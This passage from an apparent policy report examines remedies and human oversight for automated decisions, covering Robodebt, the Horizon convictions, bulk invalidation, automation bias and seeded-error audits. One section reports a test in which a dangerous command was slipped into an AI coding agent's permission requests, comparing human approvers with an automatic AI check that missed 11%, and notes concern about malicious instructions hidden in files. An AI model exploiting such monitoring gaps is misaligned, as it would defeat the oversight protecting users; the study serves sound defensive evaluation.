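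The people who most need a decision reversed may find it hardest to challenge. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. The Office of Inspector General (2026) wants the government to find out why. Some of the difference may be justified, but many nursing home residents would need someone else to appeal for them.

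Relying on appeals can also make errors profitable. If an insurer wrongly refuses 100 treatments that cost $2,000 each, and only 12 patients appeal, all successfully, it pays $24,000 and keeps $176,000. The incentive matters even if the insurer doesn't intend this, because a program that refuses too often will look successful in the accounts. An organisation can weaken the incentive by reviewing a random sample of uncontested decisions and paying for the errors it finds. It can also let doctors, relatives and advice centres appeal on a person's behalf, and automatically send every rejected appeal to an outside reviewer, as Medicare Advantage does.

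A successful challenge still corrects only one decision, even if the same fault affected many. The Office of Inspector General (2022) describes an insurer that refused a $108 claim for physical therapy because its system had picked the wrong tax number for the provider. The insurer discovered the fault when the Office asked about the claim, and reported that it might have affected 163 other claims. If the provider had appealed and a clerk had just paid the $108, the insurer might never have looked for the others.

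## Invalidating a whole class of past decisions

When one fault has produced many wrong decisions, a court, a parliament or the organisation that made them can declare all of them invalid, including those that nobody has challenged. Whoever does this has to choose the date from which the decisions stop having effect, because people will already have paid money and made plans based on them.

### Void, voidable, or invalid from now on

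Suppose a town lets a program issue taxi licences for £300 each. Two years later a court finds that the town had no legal power to leave these decisions to software. By then 2,000 drivers have paid the fee, bought cars and carried passengers.

The law could treat the licences as *void*, meaning that they were never valid. It could treat them as *voidable*, meaning that they are valid until someone with authority sets them aside. Or a court could set them aside *prospectively*, which ends them only for the future. The details vary between countries, but the usual consequences are these:

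| | Void | Voidable | Set aside prospectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| The £300 fee | The driver can claim it back | The town keeps it until a court sets the licence aside, and then normally owes it back | The town keeps it, unless the court orders a refund |
| Journeys the driver has already made | He had no licence, which may cause trouble with his insurer | Lawful while the licence stands, but open to question if the court sets it aside from the start | Lawful |
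| A driver who never goes to court | His licence is void too, though he may need a ruling to prove it | His licence stands once the time limit for a challenge has passed | He needs a new licence from now on |

A void decision looks just like a valid one until a court rules on it, so people can rarely ignore it safely. Under German law, an official decision is void only if its defect is especially serious and obvious. Otherwise it stays valid until someone has it annulled, and if nobody objects in time, it stands. This protects people who relied on the decision, but it also leaves the authority's mistakes in force.

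The fairest choice depends largely on whether the decisions gave people something or took something away. The taxi drivers did nothing wrong, and ending their licences only for the future spares them. If the program had instead fined 2,000 drivers £300 each, a prospective ruling would let the town keep £600,000 that it had no right to collect.

### Delayed and limited quashing in England and Wales

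A quashing order is a court order that deprives an official decision of legal effect. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court saw no point in delaying such an order because the decisions had been outside the government's powers from the start, so they had never had any legal effect to preserve.

For cases that began on or after 14 July 2022, section 1 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* now lets a court delay quashing a decision until a set date, limit or remove the quashing's effect on the past, or do both, and attach conditions. To the extent that the court upholds a decision in this way, the law treats the decision as if the defect had never impaired it.

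In the taxi case, the court might delay the quashing for 60 days on condition that the town issues no new licences. The drivers could keep working while the town set up a lawful procedure. But when the 60 days end, the licences count as never having been valid, even for those 60 days, unless the court has also limited the quashing's effect on the past. The government's notes on the *Judicial Review And Courts Act 2022* put no restriction on the kind of condition a court may attach, so in principle the court could let the old licences stand and require the town to refund the fees.

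Before using these powers, the court must consider the nature of the defect, any harm to good administration, and the interests of people who would gain from the quashing or who relied on the decision. It must also consider any relevant action the authority has taken or promised to take about the problem. Young, in *Judicial Review and Courts Bill reforms*, cites a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court named legal certainty and orderly administration among the values behind judicial review, alongside the rule of law.

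One of these factors could work against the victims of an automated system. The government's notes list having to pay compensation or reverse past actions as a possible harm to administration. An authority that has wrongly taken money from 400,000 people can therefore argue that repaying them would be too disruptive, which an authority that has wrongly fined one driver could not. The notes also list whether limiting the order would deny the claimant an effective remedy. Where the debts were unlawful, the need for a remedy should normally outweigh the disruption.

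Parliaments can go further and make invalid decisions valid. Australia's *Migration Amendment (Validation of Decisions) Act 2017* validated past visa decisions in case the courts struck down a secrecy provision connected with them. Another Australian law, the *Home Affairs Legislation Amendment (2025 Measures No. 1) Act 2025*, has a part headed "Validation of certain visa decisions".

### Letting an official replace a program's decision

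Australia's Migration Act lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make certain visa decisions, which then count as the minister's own. Under section 495B, in the June 2026 version in the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), the minister or a delegate may replace such a decision if three conditions hold:

- An official certificate covers the program and the decision, and states that the program was not functioning correctly.
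- The new decision is one that the minister could have made under the same provision.
- The new decision is more favourable to the applicant.

The power overrides any law to the contrary, so officials can correct a batch of bad refusals without going to court, and no applicant ends up worse off. But the minister has no duty even to consider using it, whoever asks. The certificate limits the power more, because it seems to exclude programs that work as designed but apply the wrong rule or use the wrong data.

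The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a case of bad data involving a man it calls Mr D. He had won an appeal over his protection visa, and the tribunal had sent his application back to the department for a new decision. Another division of the tribunal then found that it had no jurisdiction over him because the first division had already dealt with his case. The department recorded this finding but not the reason for it. That entry triggered the automatic cancellation of the bridging visa that let him stay while he waited for the new decision.

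His employer suspended him and the family lost its only income. He applied for a new bridging visa, and the department wrongly told him that he had no valid application pending. It rejected his next attempt because nobody had set aside the cancellation. Correcting this took more than two months and a third application. The Ombudsman found the cancellation unlawful, but the program had followed its rule on an incomplete record, so it seems nobody could have certified a malfunction.

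### How to invalidate decisions in bulk

Suppose a benefits office discovers that its program has counted holiday pay twice and so overstated some claimants' earnings. The program made 40,000 decisions between March and November.

1. *Identify the shared defect.* The office writes down exactly what went wrong: versions 4.0 to 4.2 counted holiday pay twice. If it reopened "all decisions since March", it would redo thousands of sound ones. If it reopened "all refusals", it would miss people whose benefit the program had only reduced.
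2. *Find every affected decision.* Staff search for decisions that used those versions and included holiday pay, and find 6,000. They also check a random sample of the other 34,000, in case their description of the fault was too narrow.
3. *Stop further use.* Engineers correct the rule, and staff halt any letters and debt collection that rest on the old one. This should begin as soon as the fault looks likely, before anyone has counted the cases.
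4. *Mark the decisions invalid.* Each of the 6,000 gets a status that staff and other programs can see, with the date and the name of whoever authorised it. The original decision stays on file, because the claimant may need it to prove what happened.
5. *Trace what rests on them.* Staff look for penalties, debts that the office has passed to collectors, and later refusals like Mr D's that depend on an earlier decision.
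6. *Decide again.* With holiday pay counted once, 2,500 outcomes change and 3,500 stay the same. The office needs a policy for new decisions that turn out worse for the claimant. Since the mistake was its own, it could follow section 495B and change outcomes only in the claimant's favour.
7. *Notify.* All 6,000 claimants get a letter that explains the fault and gives the new decision. The office has to look for those who have moved.
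8. *Repay.* The office pays what it owes without waiting for anyone to apply, and pays the estates of claimants who have died.

The office can do this only if it kept the right records when the program made the decisions.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The program version and rules behind each decision | Telling the 6,000 decisions from the other 34,000 |
| The data used, and where each figure came from | Checking whether the fault affected the result, and deciding again |
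| Links to later decisions, and a list of everyone who received this one | Finding penalties, refusals and debts that rest on it |
| Each sum taken, with the date and the method | Repaying the right amount |
| Current contact details | Reaching people years later |

If the office had recorded only outcomes, such as "benefit reduced by £40", staff would have to open all 40,000 files. At 15 minutes a file, that would take 10,000 hours instead of 1,500.

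### Robodebt: how averaging created debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a largely automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. The commission's overview of how the scheme worked appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

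The department compared the income that people had declared each fortnight with what their employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. If the figures differed, it told the person to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly:

*assumed fortnightly income = income the employer reported ÷ number of fortnights in the period*

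Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, and claims no benefit. She then loses the job and lives on benefit for the next 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The system bills her for A$2,600, although she declared everything correctly and owes nothing. A 10% penalty could raise the bill to A$2,860.

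Before Robodebt, the department compared the same data only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to check. Robodebt began with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years and left recipients to disprove the debts. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the department was now asking about income from up to five years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

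The debts had no legal basis because the law tied a person's benefit to their actual income in each fortnight. An annual average does not show what the person earned in any particular fortnight, so on its own it could not prove that the department had overpaid them.

### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers raised this problem in late 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal to the cabinet avoided the problem by omitting any mention of averaging and falsely stating that the method of assessing income would not change.

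Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal later set aside individual Robodebts because averaging could not prove a debt. The department complied with each ruling but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice reached the same conclusion as the tribunal members, but officials never had the firm finish it.

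The government changed course only when two recipients went to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not support a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts this way. The second case, *Amato*, then ended in a settlement and a declaration to the same effect as the Solicitor-General's advice.

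Individual challenges had therefore exposed the fault well before 2019, but each one corrected only one debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies track tribunal rulings with wider significance and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish those rulings. It also recommended that the agency normally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. These changes would make a fault harder to overlook, but officials who want to keep a scheme running could still read such a ruling and do nothing.

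### Cancelling the debts and settling twice

In May 2020 the Australian government announced that it would cancel every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging, refunding what people had paid and reducing the rest to zero. It first estimated that this covered 470,000 debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) states that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million.

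The Royal Commission gives slightly different figures of A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts. The larger sum probably includes the refunded debts, because it is so close to the court's total. If so, the government gave up about A$1 billion that it had not yet collected.

Cancelling everything spared the department from deciding each case again. It also let some people keep money they had been overpaid. That was reasonable for the sake of a quick remedy, because many payslips no longer existed and people whom the scheme had already harmed would have had to look for them.

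Recipients had begun a class action in November 2019, on the day the government announced that it would stop raising debts by averaging alone. The government made the refunds after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of that case. The refunds did not cover interest, distress or other losses, and the case continued. The Federal Court approved a first settlement in June 2021, under which the government paid A$112 million in interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* reports that the court also declared, with some qualifications, that debt decisions based solely on averaging were invalid.

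The Royal Commission then obtained evidence that the recipients' lawyers had not seen, and in 2024 they sought to reopen the settlement. Under the new deal, the government would pay up to A$548.5 million more: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). In his summary of the case, Beach calls Robodebt a "fiasco in public administration" (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The court approved the deal in June 2026 and set aside the first settlement, but people keep what they received under it.

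About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The notice proposed that A$71.25 million of the compensation go to the company that had financed the case. Under that plan, the average payment would be roughly A$3,200, but *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the amount is in dispute. The notice suggested fixed payments of A$350 to A$1,750. People who prefer an individual assessment can claim more, including up to A$50,000 for personal injury, but have to wait longer. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual ones in mid-2028, 13 years after the pilots.

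The number of registrations is less than a third of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Some of the others may have had no further loss to claim, but anyone who missed the deadline gets nothing from the new settlement. The 2020 refunds reached far more people because the government used its own records to work out whom it owed.

The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. Instead, Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily.

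### Quashing verdicts that relied on Horizon

A computer's output can also corrupt decisions that people make. From 1999 the UK's Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Errors in the system could make it look as if money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015 prosecutors, mostly the Post Office itself, took more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches to court for offences such as theft and false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office failed to disclose evidence of Horizon's faults.

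In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but by early 2024 courts had overturned only about 100 convictions in all. Some of the people convicted had died, and others did not want to deal with the courts again.

Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which on 24 May 2024 quashed all the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions. The alleged offence had to be of a listed type, such as theft or fraud, and to fall between September 1996 and the end of 2018. The convicted person had to have been working in a post office business, at a branch that used Horizon at the time. The method was fast because officials could check these conditions from files without weighing the evidence again. Scotland passed its own law.

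Many lawyers objected that Parliament was doing the courts' work. Judges and juries decide who is guilty, and if politicians can overturn verdicts in a case that has aroused public sympathy, they may later do so for people with better connections. The government replied that the scandal was exceptional and that separate appeals would take too long. Parliament could, for example, have passed a law that presumed these convictions unsafe and let the Court of Appeal quash them in batches unless prosecutors objected. That would have left the decision with judges, but elderly people would have waited longer to be cleared.

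The Act probably also cleared some guilty people. The government admitted this but said the Act was still justified. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal rejected three of 42 appeals because Horizon's figures had not been essential to those prosecutions. Nobody can apply that share to the other convictions, because the 42 appeals were not a random sample.

The Act leaves out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld. This respects the judges but oddly means that someone who appealed early and lost remains convicted, while a colleague who faced similar evidence and never appealed is cleared. The Act also excludes cases that rested on Capture, a program that some branches had used before Horizon. Any class with a precise boundary will leave out some people with similar claims, so whoever defines it should give them another way to seek relief.

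### When cancelling decisions is the mistake

Invalidating decisions in bulk can harm people who relied on them in good faith. In financial markets, a trade that one side regrets often benefits the other, so exchanges need rules for when to cancel trades.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, later counted more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40 p.m. Some shares sold for a cent or less and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, cancelled all these trades under their rules on "clearly erroneous" transactions.

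For a share that stood at $40 at 2:40 p.m., the lower limit was $16. Someone who sold at $15.90 got the share back, while someone who sold at $16.10 lost $23.90. Cancelling could hurt buyers who had already resold their shares. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $38 would seem to have made $23. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, he would still have to deliver a share, and buying one at $40 would leave him with a $2 loss.

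The exchanges had chosen the 60% limit after the event, and traders told the regulators that not knowing which trades would be cancelled made them reluctant to trade in a crisis. In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed limits. When an event affects more than 20 stocks, for example, exchanges now generally cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. Because of these limits, most of Knight Capital's accidental trades in 2012 stood, and exchanges cancelled those in only six stocks.

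Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cancelled trades without such a rule. On 19 April 2017 a fault on its platform cut off the program that supplied most of the prices. The platform then treated some customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically used their bitcoin to buy ether, another cryptocurrency. Almost all the remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The normal price was about 0.04, so B2C2 received about 250 times what its ether was worth. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

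B2C2 sued, and in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held by four judges to one that Quoine had broken its contract. The contract described a filled order as irreversible. A separate document mentioned cancelling trades at abnormal prices, but the court found that it was not part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because B2C2 had taken advantage of an obvious mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software, since the software simply carried out his instructions. He had set the fallback price to guard against missing data and had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have allowed the reversal, because any trader who saw the price would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

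His approach gives the more sensible result in this case, because B2C2 had done nothing to earn 250 times the market price. It is harder to apply when the price is double or half the normal one, because honest traders may disagree about whether there was a mistake. Quoine could have avoided the problem by writing a price limit into its contract with customers before the fault occurred.

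## Giving people the authority, time and practice to override

Every remedy depends on someone being able to use it. A caseworker may have the authority to cancel a wrong benefit cut but let it through because she has too many files to read or her manager dislikes corrections.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an overseer needs four things to be effective: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three also make her morally responsible for what happens. An organisation that withholds any of those three therefore has little justification for blaming her when the system fails.

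| Condition | What the organisation can do | How to see that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Give her an account that can change the outcome without a manager's consent | She cancels a test decision and it takes effect anyway |
| Knowledge | Show her evidence that the program lacks, and train her on its past failures | She cannot name a fact that would make the output wrong |
| Self-control | Limit the length and monotony of her shifts | She catches fewer errors in the last hour than in the first |
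| Intention | Drop targets that reward speed or agreement | She corrects errors that cost the organisation money more often than errors that cost claimants |

In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

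An explanation of a program's output does not always give overseers the knowledge they need. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients they read about. When a program recommended the wrong treatment with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

Self-control depends partly on how the organisation designs the job. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. Investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber had done too little to ensure she was watching the road. Sterz and colleagues observe that oversight will fail if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

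The EU's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on whether 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending intended to follow an AI system's recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Telling such staff that they may override the system will not make decisions fairer if they think their employer prefers the biased result.

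### How wrong suggestions affect radiologists

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured it in 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. They rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on the standard scale, and saw a rating they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

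| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't isolate the harm, because the right suggestions may have raised accuracy on the other images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated. The study therefore measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

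In a smaller study from 2026, ten readers assessed mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The analysis covered 60 cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in cancer cases the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for less time when they used the tool.

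False alarms did not have the same effect. On healthy images that the tool wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. A reader can check the spot an alarm marks and reject the alarm, but nothing prompts her to look for a tumour the tool missed. The study had ten readers, who all worked unaided first, so its results are not conclusive. They suggest that an organisation should have people check some of the cases its program passes as well as those it flags.

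### Why Polish advisers rarely changed a profile

Advisers in Poland's job centres seldom overrode the profiling program introduced in 2014, partly because they feared having to explain a correction. To change a result, they had to type in a justification. The program assigned each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. About a third were put in the third profile, for which most offices had almost nothing to offer, and they could not appeal.

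Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that advisers changed 0.58% of the profiles. Yet 49.3% of advisers had changed at least one, so many evidently knew how. They had little time to make changes. Each adviser was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and in December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes. The program filled in eight of the 24 answers from existing records, which left the adviser about 20 seconds for each of the other 16.

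The low figure did not mean staff trusted the program. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

The figure also did not capture all of the advisers' influence. The program listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but homelessness was not one of them. Some advisers chose the nearest answer, such as "too much competition". Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such practices as ways of working around the system without openly correcting it. When open correction is risky, staff may use their judgement where nobody can review it. In this case, the claimant could not see which answers the adviser had ticked.

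The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law what data the program could use. The advisers' corrections do not appear to have contributed to that outcome.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

For programmers who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time, the difficulty is instead that nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

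Testers refused the command in only 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a second AI model, blocked the same command in 937 cases, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused, so requiring the testers' approval as well as the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands.

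Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Real users approve 97% of such requests, so they may not be much stricter, though most of the requests are probably safe. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

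The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people down. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he notes that the automatic check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of these rejections must reflect preference rather than danger, but they show that the same people will disagree with the agent when it asks about something they care about. An organisation could therefore have the agent ask for approval less often, and only for decisions that matter.

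### Reviewers who did catch the errors

People sometimes overrule a program when it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who answer a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a program that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault gave some families wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

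In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants chose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They were seven percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm when they could adjust the prediction. But they intervened less often on the least accurate predictions, and the final decisions became less accurate.

The hotline staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's history, so a score that left out three earlier reports would look odd. The Polish advisers could question the person in front of them, but had 20 seconds per answer. The testers could read the dangerous command, but it came in a long series of similar requests. The radiologists had the whole image and still made mistakes, perhaps because a suspicious shadow is harder to judge than a missing record.

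Extra paperwork alone does not explain the difference, because both the hotline staff and the Polish advisers faced it. Independent evidence and enough time to use it seem to matter more. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because no study varied these factors one by one across all the settings. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) similarly concludes from the Polish case in *How Context Matters* that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape oversight, as do the limits of human attention.

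### Turning the checklist into a routine

In May 2026 the EU's data protection supervisor published a self-assessment tool, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It lists good practices but mostly leaves open how often to apply them. A benefits office could organise the main ones like this:

| When | What the office does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
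| Every shift | Caps the number of files per reviewer and gives reviewers no other work at the same time | Files reviewed and time per file |
| Every week | Inserts test errors that cannot affect a real claimant | The share that reviewers catch, and how quickly |
| Every month | Checks a sample of logged decisions, both favourable and unfavourable, and analyses all overrides | Errors in each group |
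| Every quarter | Has reviewers decide some cases without the program, and practises stopping it | Differences from the program's results; time to halt |
| After an update or a failure | Revises the training and looks for the cause of any failure instead of a culprit | What it changed |

The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. If the office checks a random 10% of its decisions, it has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of 20 wrong decisions that share a fault. If the fault affects only five decisions, the chance falls to 41%. The office can improve its chance of catching rare faults by sampling more heavily where the harm would be greatest or the program's confidence is lowest. Sampling finds errors after the decisions have taken effect, so it cannot replace review beforehand.

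For decisions with serious consequences, the checklist calls for two people to review each one independently. If each catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. The gain shrinks if both see the program's answer first, because the same plausible suggestion may mislead both. It shrinks further if the second reviewer also sees the first one's verdict.

Reviewers also need the authority to halt the whole system when they suspect a wider fault, without risking reprisals. A job description alone won't secure this, so the office can also name one person on each shift who may halt the program without asking permission, promise in writing that a needless halt in good faith will not count against her, and leave the lost hours out of her team's targets. Managers should also count the needless halts. If there has never been one, staff may be waiting until they are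 certain, as Knight Capital's staff did while the losses grew.

An organisation can satisfy every item on the checklist and still have reviewers who miss most errors, because many of the items describe what the organisation does, not how well its reviewers perform. The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to make up for a bad program. If a system needs frequent intervention to avoid harm, it should not be used until it is fixed.

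### Practising before an emergency

An override may fail in practice because a password has expired or the only person with authority to use it is on holiday. The office can find such problems by rehearsing the override.

Suppose the benefits office sends its payment file to the bank at 6 p.m. At 4 p.m. on an ordinary day, a drill leader adds fictional claimants whose benefits have been wrongly stopped, then times how long staff take to notice the errors, understand the problem, decide to act and halt the file. Over five drills, they take 70, 80, 95, 110 and 210 minutes. The average of 113 minutes is within the two hours available, but in one of the five drills the file would have gone out before staff halted it.

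In the slow drill, staff spent two hours trying to reach the one manager who could approve a halt. Giving the duty officer the authority to halt the file would have removed almost all of that delay, while training staff to spot errors faster would have saved a few minutes. The office can tell which change would save the most time only if it times each stage separately. It should also hold some drills at night or with its usual tools unavailable, and run the first drills on a copy of the system in case the halt itself causes damage.

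To practise restoring from a real backup, staff load last night's copy onto a separate machine, using only the accounts and instructions they would have in an emergency. They start the program, compare a sample of records with the originals and note how long everything took. If restoring takes nine hours and claimants can wait only four, the office needs a faster method even though the backup works. Staff should also check, on the copy, whether the account that runs the program can delete the backups. Alexey Grigorev lost his snapshots because of this weakness.

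In a trial reversal, the office creates a fictional claimant, lets the program refuse her benefit and then reverses the refusal. Over the next few days, someone checks whether the refusal remains in any system that received it: the payment system, the letter queue, the fraud team's risk scores, the monthly statistics or the debt collector's files. If it remained only in the risk scores, a real claimant in her position would have got her money back but still faced extra checks the following year.

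Outside firms have to agree to such a test beforehand, or a debt collector may try to trace a fictitious person. The office can also follow a few real reversals from the previous month. This shows whether the process works when nobody has prepared for a test, but if a correction failed, a real person has already been harmed.

### What an override rate can tell

The EDPS suggests the override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change or reject, as one indicator of oversight. Like the dismissal rate for drug alerts, it means little on its own. Here are four offices that each review 1,000 decisions:

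| Office | Wrong before review | Overrides | Errors among those overrides | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 (1%) | 10 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 10 (1%) | 10 | 190 |
| C | 300 | 300 (30%) | 300 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 300 (30%) | 6 | 308 |

Offices A and B have the same low override rate, but A's reviewers corrected every error and B's missed 95% of them. Offices C and D have the same high rate, but C's reviewers corrected the errors of a terrible program, while D's overrode a good program at random and made its results far worse. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the program's recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the recommendations were usually right or the officers missed the errors.

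The Dutch regulator suggests slipping false outputs, called seeded errors, into reviewers' work. These help to tell these cases apart because the organisation knows the right answer to each seeded error. Airports use a version called Threat Image Projection, in which software adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The fault in Allegheny County's scores accidentally provided the same kind of test.

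The organisation also needs to insert outputs that it knows are correct, to see how often reviewers reject those. It can then estimate how many genuine decisions are wrong:

*error rate = (override rate − share of correct outputs rejected) ÷ (share of errors caught − share of correct outputs rejected)*

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors (60%), reject two of 100 correct test outputs (2%) and override 5% of real decisions. The estimated error rate is (5 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2), or about 5.2%. This means about 52 of every 1,000 real decisions were wrong. Reviewers caught about 31 of these, missed 21 and overturned 19 correct decisions. These figures can't be calculated from the 5% override rate alone.

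Small errors in the inputs can change the estimate considerably. If reviewers reject 4% of correct outputs instead of 2%, the same calculation gives about 18 wrong decisions per 1,000 instead of 52. With only 100 correct test outputs, that two-point difference could easily arise by chance, so the office should pool several months of results before drawing conclusions.

Seeded errors also have to resemble the program's real mistakes. If the office inserts a claimant born in 1850, every reviewer will catch the error, and the test will overstate how well they catch real ones. Past errors found through appeals are a good source, though they leave out the kinds of mistake nobody has complained about. The office should insert few enough errors that reviewers don't start expecting one in every batch, which would make them more alert than in normal work.

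Approving a seeded error must not stop a real person's benefit, so the office can use fictional claimants or block the result before it reaches the payment system. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when. Managers should first look at what the missed errors have in common. If most reviewers miss the same error, the cause is probably what the screen shows them or how much time they get. Punishing individuals for it would teach the others to reject anything doubtful, making the office more like office D.

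## Choosing a mechanism by what it costs

Even a benefits office with excellent reviewers has to choose which files they read, because their time costs money and each file they review makes other claimants wait longer.

### Four questions

An organisation can narrow the choice by answering four questions about each type of automated decision.

1. *How long until the first effect?* If that is too soon for a person to step in, and the organisation can't hold the decision back, it has to set limits in advance.
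2. *Can anyone restore the effect?* For AI agents, the reversibility classes in *Can You Undo It?* offer a ready-made scale. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.
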